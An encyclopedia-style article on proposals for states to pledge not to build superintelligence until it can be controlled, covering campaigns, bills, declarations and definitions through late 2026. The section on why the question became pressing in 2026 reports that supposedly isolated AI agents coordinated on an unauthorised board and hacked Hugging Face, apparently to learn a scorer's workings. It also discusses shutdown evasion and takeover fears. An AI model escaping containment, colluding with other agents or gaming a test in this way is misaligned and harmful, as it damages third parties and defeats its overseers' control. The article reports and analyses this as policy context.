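# National pledges not to build superintelligence before it can be reliably controlled

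## What a pledge not to build superintelligence is

A national pledge not to build superintelligence is a state's public promise not to develop artificial intelligence far more capable than any person, or let others develop it on the state's territory, at least until somebody has shown that people can control it. Scientists, campaigners and some politicians have urged governments to make this promise since 2023. As of 4 December 2026, no government appears to have done so.

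The idea comes from arms control, where governments have sometimes renounced a weapon, or a way of using it, by announcement, without a treaty. This approach fits superintelligence less well because private companies do most AI development, experts disagree about the point at which an AI counts as superintelligent, and the computers that would train it also run chatbots and office software.

### Superintelligence, frontier AI and control

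Superintelligence means AI that would greatly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote on 30 November 2026 that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. A superintelligent system would have to surpass them in practically every domain and by a wide margin.

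Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, a standard that moves every few months, while superintelligence is defined by comparison with people. A state that pledges not to build superintelligence can therefore let its companies keep improving today's models until they come close to it, whereas a pause on frontier AI would stop that work now.

American officials confuse the term by using "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI of any kind. They do so because President Trump announced in September 2026 that the United States would rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence" (CNA, *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always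 Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). He meant ordinary military AI, and the two leaders promised nothing about superintelligence.

Control is the ability of people to direct, correct and stop an AI system, even when it would otherwise act differently. Researchers call a system "aligned" if it pursues what its makers intend. If alignment fails, people who have control can still correct or stop the system. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders concede that even with perfect alignment "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne contrasts superintelligence with nuclear warheads, which cannot improve themselves, copy themselves or resist being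 shut down. He expects a superintelligent system to be capable of all three.

### A pledge, a law and a treaty

A pledge binds a state only politically. The government that makes it can withdraw it, no court will enforce it, and the only consequences of breaking it are those that rivals, allies and voters choose to impose.

A national law binds companies and individuals inside the country, and prosecutors and courts enforce it until the legislature repeals it. The fullest example is still only a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in Washington on 23 September 2026. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a permanent ban and a new Cabinet-level department to police the industry. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (HK01, 2026) lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals,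 and forced dissolution and loss of assets for companies.

Bloomington, Indiana, went further than Congress in early November by passing a ban on superintelligence. Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote it, told Indiana Public Media that the city cannot currently enforce it (*Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere*, 2026). He hopes that hundreds of cities will copy the ban and force higher-level lawmakers to address the subject.

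A treaty binds states to one another under international law. It takes longer than a pledge because governments must negotiate and ratify it, but it can provide for inspectors and give the other parties a legal claim against a state that cheats. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, who runs talks between governments and AI laboratories, cites the ozone agreements as a precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 established common definitions and a forum for comparing data, but set no binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Seven weeks later, researchers published the discovery of the ozone hole, and two years after that governments agreed to the binding Montreal Protocol. Because the Vienna Convention was itself a treaty, the case shows states moving from a weak treaty to a strong one, and is weaker evidence that a lone declaration will lead to law.

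The usual reason for a state to make a promise that nobody can enforce is confidence-building, which means lowering a rival's fear without a binding agreement. The phrase came into wide use with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political document in which 35 states, including the Cold War rivals, agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least three weeks ahead. No state had to cut its forces, but a general who saw tanks gathering across the border could check them against the announcements before assuming an attack.

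The same reasoning applies to AI. Each of two states hurries partly because it expects the other to build superintelligence first. If one credibly declares that it will not build it, the other has less reason to hurry, and both gain a public standard for judging later conduct. Miailhe recalls that Washington and Beijing made a similar but narrower agreement in November 2024, not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is weaker still. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the two governments left it out of every written statement after the talks, so a rival can hardly hold a leader to it.

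A pledge on superintelligence would also require much more than Helsinki did. The country making it would give up something, possibly something very valuable, and a rival would have to believe the pledge.

### The parts of a pledge

Suppose a government announced, "We will not build superintelligence, or allow anyone under our jurisdiction to build it, until an independent panel of scientists finds that people can reliably control it. We will open our largest data centres to foreign inspectors." This announcement contains the six parts that any such pledge needs.

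**The thing forgone** is superintelligence, and the drafter's trouble starts there. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared the Bloomington ordinance to a ban on drugs that are "too strong", and asked how anyone would know. A drafter can name something easier to observe instead. The Sanders–Casar bill covers systems that show warning signs, such as evading shutdown commands or improving themselves, and it would pause work on advanced systems at or above 10^25 FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total spent in training is a common measure of a model's scale.)

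**The release condition** is the event that ends the restraint, here the panel's finding. A pledge without one is unconditional. The American bill's ban on superintelligence is permanent, but its pause on large systems would end once the new department was working and had a safety review in place. The public call that Browne signed in 2025 had two release conditions: scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely, and widespread public consent.

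**The standard of control** determines what the panel must find. In the invented pledge, that depends on the meaning of "reliably". It might mean that an off switch worked in every test, or that the switch would work even against a system clever enough to behave well during tests and resist afterwards. Engineers can build the off switch, but whether anyone can meet the harder standard is an open research question. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", a remark that Common Dreams reprinted.

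**The certifier** is the person, body or process whose finding counts as proof. The invented pledge names a panel but doesn't specify who appoints it or whether it includes scientists from a rival country. "Scientific consensus" is vaguer, since no one has the official role of declaring that a consensus exists.

A pledge might bind only the state's own agencies, or also every company and university under its jurisdiction. The choice matters more for AI than it did for warheads, because a pledge covering only state agencies would miss the most likely builders. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) documents that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing has grown rapidly while that of governments and universities has shrunk. Some pledges would also include a reciprocity condition, binding the state only while others hold back too.

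**The means of checking** are inspectors or some substitute, such as tracking where advanced chips go. Without either, a rival can rely only on spying and trust.

The six parts also help show what an actual text commits its author to. OpenAI's leaders wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, but they also propose "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which assumes that someone builds it. Their suggested standard for passing the first capability threshold is whether people can still monitor the model, and their suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But they name no outside certifier, and no state has to honour a company's commitment.

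### Whose pledge would matter

Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so the states that host those chips would give up the most by making such a pledge. Miailhe puts the United States at roughly 75% of global AI computing capacity, China at 15% and the European Union at about 5%. The first two figures match a dataset of 500 machines from the research group Epoch AI, in which the United States has about three-quarters of total performance and China 15%. Miailhe gives no source for the European figure.

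Epoch AI estimates that its dataset covered only 10–20% of global capacity as of March 2025. The computing performance of AI supercomputers had been doubling every nine months, so figures from early 2025 soon go out of date. A machine's location is also a poor guide to who uses it, because a company in one country can rent machines in another through the cloud. The ranking seems reliable, though, because Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, with data updated in November 2026, still has the United States and China far ahead of everyone else. A pledge by either would remove a leading contender, at least on paper, and a pledge by both would cover around nine-tenths of the capacity that Epoch counted.

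Elsewhere a promise not to build is cheap, because the state could not build superintelligence soon anyway, and a rival will learn little from it. A smaller state can still do several useful things with one:

- It can close its territory. Browne wants Britain to prohibit development on British soil first and then gather a coalition for a global ban. A state that hosts foreign companies' data centres could refuse them for this purpose, which matters precisely because users can rent machines from afar.
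- It can close its market. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argues in a statement on the UN's September 2026 debates that every country should license AI developers and exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. President Macron of France has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The EU may hold 5% of the computers, but it also has some 450 million consumers.
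- It can withhold supplies. The Netherlands has a negligible share of AI computing and is home to ASML, the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips.
- It can help to judge. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year, as WSOC-TV reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

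Only the first of these follows from the promise. The others are separate policies that a state could adopt without any pledge, though a government would struggle to justify demanding restraint from foreign companies while reserving the right to build superintelligence itself.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps of a task by itself.) The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills and believed they were isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its incident report of August 2026. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Brief independent investigation of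 agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

None of these agents was superintelligent, and METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. One failed containment at one company cannot settle whether people could control a far more capable system. But it is relevant to the "stop" part of the definition of control, because OpenAI could not stop activity it had not noticed. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, though he gave no probability.

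Measurements of how quickly models were improving added to the alarm. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its estimate was 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026. METR considers its tasks unreliable beyond 16 hours. It has since corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to a fifth. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months on METR's stricter measure, which requires an 80% success rate.

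A third number concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, and people supervised the work, so the figure is best read as a sign of the trend. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". He also said that the AI Security Institute thinks, though it is not certain, that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them.

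### What governments have signed instead

The text that comes closest to a pledge is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published on 21 September with the names of 22 leaders. The leaders declare that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They ask companies for mandatory testing before release and UN members to explore a new international institution. They do not promise to refrain from building anything, and the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

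Britain and France signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November, along with seven other states and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories commit to work towards common evaluations and to share reports of serious incidents. The developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training. The declaration touches on the standard of control and on checking, but no signatory pledges not to build superintelligence.

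The United States, which has the most to forgo, has moved the other way. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that it opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). His administration relies domestically on a voluntary accord with six companies, which have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Xi has said that AI should remain under human control, but this does not commit China to any particular restraint. More than 70 British MPs and members of the unelected House of Lords asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester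 compact" on AI in November 2027. He has proposed four guardrails: human control, openness by developers, independent oversight and keeping the technology from "bad actors".

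## Calls for a pledge since 2023 and how governments have answered

### From a six-month pause to red lines

In the first campaign for restraint, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on 22 March 2023 asking AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office three years later, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". The laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed the moratorium.

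The limit the letter proposed was fairly clear, since everyone could tell roughly which models would be larger than GPT-4. The letter was weaker on how the pause should end. Signatories expected laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, but they set no test for whether the rules worked, so a laboratory could have paused for that long and resumed without settling anything about control.

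On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. The statement included no specific action, which probably made it easier for them to sign. Later campaigners have found it useful as an admission of the technology's dangers by the people building it.

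More specific demands came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed several red lines, or things no AI system should ever be able to do, such as copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to agree on verifiable red lines. In both meetings, they stopped short of asking any state to pledge not to build superintelligence. Their red lines apply to what a system does, however intelligent it is, and they wanted states to adopt them together. A government could pledge on its own to observe the Beijing line on self-improvement, but the scientists did not request that.

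Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, brought the same idea to the United Nations on 22 September 2025, when she announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly's 80th session. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley ran the campaign. They asked governments to agree on international "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations. The individuals include nine former heads of state or ministers, ten Nobel laureates, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton.

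The organisers left governments to decide where the limits should lie, citing the international rules on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. They also argued that only an international agreement could manage a technology that crosses borders. By that argument, a lone state's pledge is a first step at best. On 4 December 2026 the deadline was less than four weeks away, and neither the leaders' call of September nor the Paris Declaration of November contains such a limit.

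### A prohibition with conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which Browne signed. (The institute's website now dates its press release March 2026.) The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably". The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, a somewhat lower bar than outperforming them at essentially all such tasks.

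*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories who agree on little else. They include the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did former Irish president Mary Robinson, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

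Support was broad partly because the signatories had to give up little. A pause at GPT-4 would have stopped work already under way in 2023, with costs for companies and their customers. A prohibition on superintelligence concerns something nobody had built, and the institute presented it as compatible with rapid progress on AI tools for health, energy and education. Russell went further, arguing that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the release conditions better than the word "prohibition" and makes the statement easier to defend. But it obscures the fact that if superintelligence is only a few steps beyond ordinary frontier models, a government would have to stop ordinary development at some point to honour the ban, and the statement does not specify when.

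The signatories did not say who should impose the prohibition. Only lawmakers can do so, so the demand is in effect addressed to states. A single state could meet it within its own borders by passing a law.

The institute followed this on 4 March 2026 with the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of principles shared by conservative, progressive and civil society groups. The institute described the principles as defining the goals of an emerging "pro-human" movement. The declaration is part of an effort to build a political coalition in the United States, where the institute had launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation a month earlier.

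### Tools for slowing down

By the summer of 2026 the leading demands had shifted to other subjects. In July, participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, meeting at a papal estate outside Rome, adopted the Rome Declaration, which mostly concerns nuclear weapons. Two passages in the full text, titled *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), are about AI development in general.

The laureates and other participants asked governments, companies and international organisations to "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" through shared mechanisms such as verification and outside evaluations. A government can meet this request by building those mechanisms, without deciding to slow down.

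The other passage comes closer to a pledge than anything else in these calls. It holds that no organisation should start, and "no government should permit", fully automated recursive self-improvement without the means to monitor the systems and, if necessary, halt them. Any government could adopt that sentence now, on its own. It specifies what the state would give up, would bind companies as well as public agencies, and lets the restraint end once people can monitor and stop the process. But it does not specify who would judge whether they can. It also would not rule out every route to superintelligence, since a company could in principle get there with people involved at every stage of the research.

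On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei signed, along with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

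The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them and concluded that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground, and that the companies therefore want a neutral party to verify that everyone has slowed. The same reasoning applies to states, and it explains why people who fear recursive self-improvement might still see little point in a national pledge without verification tools.

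The demands changed considerably between 2023 and 2026, but later ones did not replace earlier ones. In 2023 signatories of the pause letter wanted laboratories to stop for six months. In 2025 signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence wanted a legal prohibition on superintelligence until two conditions were met. By mid-2026 prominent insiders were asking governments to make a later slowdown possible. The prohibition still had active campaigners in late 2026, and Senator Sanders still wants both a pause and a ban. Bengio signed both the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence, and Amodei has moved from the one-sentence warning of 2023 to asking for the means to slow his own industry.

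### Legislators in Britain and Canada

ControlAI, a campaign group that works mainly by persuading individual legislators, has brought the demand for a prohibition to parliaments. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the UK's parliament and devolved legislatures supported its British campaign for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. In 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers went further and wrote to Burnham asking for a ban on superintelligence. The government turned down the request.

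In Canada, ControlAI has gathered signatures for a statement urging the federal government to negotiate a ban on superintelligence with other countries, on the principle of "trust but verify", a phrase Ronald Reagan used about nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union. Liberal MPs Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, both former cabinet ministers, signed it, as did four Conservatives, an independent and seven senators. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, the Quebec nationalist party. Outside parliament, Hinton, Russell and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo endorsed it.

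The Canadian signatories describe protection from superintelligence "at home and abroad" as a national security priority, but they ask their government only to negotiate. Canada would not have to renounce anything during the talks. The resulting regime would need detailed terms, such as those in the draft agreement by Aaron Scher and co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, before any rival could verify it.

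### What the calls ask of a single state

None of the demands quoted so far is for one government to declare on its own, without a law or treaty, that it will not build superintelligence. The Red Lines campaign and the Canadian statement call for international agreement. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition, which could be national or international, and "Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government for support and research. The Rome passage on self-improvement would work as a declaration, but the laureates addressed it to all governments. Browne makes the most explicit case for one state acting alone, proposing that Britain go first, but he wants a legal prohibition.

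Campaigners have reasons to seek a law without a declaration first, since a law would bind the companies most likely to build superintelligence and would outlast a change of prime minister. A declaration's main advantages are that a prime minister can make one in an afternoon and other states hear it immediately, but campaigners would still need to get a law passed afterwards.

The existing texts nonetheless give a government most of the wording it would need for a pledge. A state could adapt the Statement on Superintelligence to announce that it will neither develop superintelligence nor permit its development until the statement's two conditions are met. The pledge would have the same gaps as the statement, including its failure to specify who would certify that the conditions are met.

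### The leaders' call and its critics

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, led the effort behind *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Finland's presidential office published with 22 signatories. They represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The press and campaigners have sometimes miscounted them as 22 countries. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Kenya, Kazakhstan, South Africa, Singapore, Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The organisers left the call open for other leaders to endorse.

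Its central sentence, that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", could be read as an implicit pledge. Taken literally, it would bar a state from allowing anyone to build a system that nobody can control. But this would apply to superintelligence only if the signatories accepted that nobody could control it, and most of the companies trying to build it say they can keep control. The sentence also does not specify who is responsible for keeping AI under control.

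Beyond testing before release, the leaders want companies to publish safety protocols and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such a meeting is the closest the leaders come to proposing a response triggered by a model's capabilities. They do not name the thresholds, and no signatory commits to stopping when a model reaches one.

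Matthias Spielkamp, managing director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the aim of averting harm but rejected the approach. According to cash.ch, he said politicians were overlooking that control was slipping over the companies, not the technology. A worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, he argued, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. He called for the EU and the US government to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to make developers liable. He said the irresponsible conduct would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

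The Future of Life Institute was friendlier but asked for more. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, issued three days after the leaders' call, Aguirre (2026) called the week's proposals for pacing and coordination "welcome" but wanted "practical solutions". Besides the licensing and market exclusion he has urged on every country, he demanded criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement. On 28 September the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, responded directly to the leaders' call under a headline urging governments to make companies limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

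Spielkamp and Aguirre disagree about what has gone wrong. Spielkamp sees an ordinary failure to police powerful companies, which suggests that states need better enforcement, not new promises. Aguirre thinks the technology could escape everyone's control, including its makers', and a fine imposed afterwards would not help. But they make the same strong point about delay. Eight EU member states signed the call, as did the president of the Commission, which enforces EU rules on the largest AI models. These signatories could act on companies in the European market without waiting for the United States or China.

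The leaders could answer that Europe does not host most of the computers or the leading developers, so European fines might change how a company sells its models without changing what it builds in Texas or Inner Mongolia. They could add that an international institution, though slow, is the only item on either side's list that could eventually reach both the United States and China. But neither country signed, which weakens this answer.

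### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two largest AI powers have been dealing with each other separately. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September, the White House announced in a fact sheet a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. It also announced a channel for the two sides to contact each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what either side would have to report.

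A hotline like this is a confidence-building measure of the kind found in the Helsinki Accords. It could keep either government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. That would be useful after a summer in which one company's agents broke into another's systems, but it would not commit either government to giving up any kind of AI.

The Shenzhen understanding of 19 November does contain a limit, but Bessent described it in different ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports what he told CNBC the next day. He first said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover everything from choosing targets to routing supplies. He then said the systems should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin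 without a person involved. The later versions do not cover minor operations, and he did not define "major". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

There is no agreed text to settle the matter. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. At a press conference, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", which is a broader and vaguer aim than Bessent's. The Epoch Times asked the White House for more detail but had received no answer when it published.

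Even under the most demanding version, either country could build a superintelligent system and still comply, as long as a person approved the attacks it planned. Bessent told CNBC that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States "must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese users rent.

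The episode gives modest encouragement to advocates of a pledge. Two governments that describe themselves as rivals in AI accepted a shared limit while still competing. Trump, who rejects international regulation, also told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", so long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. But requiring human approval for major attacks is a small concession for either military, since few commanders want to give up that decision anyway. Forgoing superintelligence would be a much larger concession for a government that expects to build it.

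### The American bill

The bill by Sanders and Casar is the only national text that would forbid superintelligence outright. Earlier, in March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to slow the industry by proposing a moratorium on AI data centres. Sanders's office cited the 2023 pause letter in support of the moratorium.

Sanders and Casar announced the new bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model. Some press accounts say they introduced it that day, but Sanders's office described it as forthcoming in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day.

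The bill's definition of superintelligence changed between its announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, applies the ban to any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would include AI as good as a capable person, which is far short of superintelligence. The sponsors' later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Both versions add a second test, unrelated to general intelligence, of whether the system could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

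HK01 reports that the introduced bill would forbid anyone, not only developers, to possess or fund superintelligence. The ban would also cover systems showing "precursor" traits, which include evading shutdown, self-improvement, unauthorised cyberattacks, and greater skill at designing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Some systems of 2026 might already qualify, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without authorisation.

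During the pause on advanced AI, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune any covered model, or deploy one they had not yet released. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* adds that the secretary for AI would adjust the threshold of 10^25 FLOP each year. The pause would end only once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its safety rules. An opponent in the White House could therefore prolong it by failing to staff the department, or end it quickly by appointing people who write weak rules. Meeting these conditions would not show that anyone can control a superintelligent system, but it doesn't have to, because the bill's ban on superintelligence has no end date.

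The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements, work with allies and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world". No other national text comes as close to a declaration aimed at foreign governments. According to the bill's sponsors, the American ban would not depend on China or any other country accepting a similar one. Critics who worry about American competitiveness will find this the hardest feature to accept.

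*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that several AI company employees endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who was speaking for himself. The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. By early November neither chamber had passed it, and the House version was with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate version with the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

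Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, urged her party to put the pause and the ban at the top of its agenda from its first day in charge. On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and called again for both measures (Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. If the new Congress passed it, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans. His administration's Executive Order 14409 already rules out compulsory licences for new models, a much milder measure than a ban.

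### The official texts compared

The table compares these texts and the Paris Declaration of 9 November with the six parts of a pledge. Only the American bill would have the state give up superintelligence, and it is still a proposal.

| Text | What the state gives up | Release condition | Standard of control | Certifier | Who is bound | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' call, 21 September 2026 | Nothing | None | "Human direction, oversight and control", with no test | None; asks for independent evaluators | Nobody | Asks UN members to explore an institution that could enable verification |
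| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Nothing | None | None | None | The two governments, politically | Channel for reporting incidents; content undefined |
| Shenzhen understanding, 19 November 2026 | Major military operations without human involvement | None | A person takes part; degree undefined | None | The two governments, by spoken assurance | None announced |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 | Nothing | None | Developers keep shutdown mechanisms for models within their control | None; signatories work towards common evaluations | Nine states and nine companies, politically | Shared reports of serious incidents |
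| Sanders–Casar bill, introduced 23 September 2026; not law | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits; for a time, advanced AI | None for superintelligence; for the pause, a staffed department with safety rules | None for superintelligence; departmental safety rules for other advanced AI | The new department, for advanced AI only | Every person and entity under US jurisdiction | Federal monitoring at home; agreements still to negotiate abroad |

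## Defining the thing a state would promise not to build

Sanders and Casar rewrote their definition of superintelligence in the three weeks between announcing their bill and introducing it. A government drafting a pledge would also find the term hard to define, but it would be less free to revise its definition after an announcement, because rivals who saw the change would have reason to doubt the rest of the text.

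Drafters can define what the pledge rules out by naming an outcome (AI that outperforms all humans), a measured capability (a score on a test), a scale of training (a number of FLOP) or an activity (letting AI systems do the research that produces better ones). The choice determines what officials have to measure, and whether they find out that the pledge covers a system before or after a company builds it.

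### By outcome

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "superintelligence" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Nautilus notes. He meant an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. Later definitions set different thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Sanders and Casar require only that AI exceed humans across "most domains", with no minimum margin.

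These wordings also don't specify which humans the system is compared with. A system might outperform every individual at every task and still do worse than a company of ten thousand specialists. A pledge that compares the system with humanity's combined effort would permit a much more powerful system than one that compares it with the best single person.

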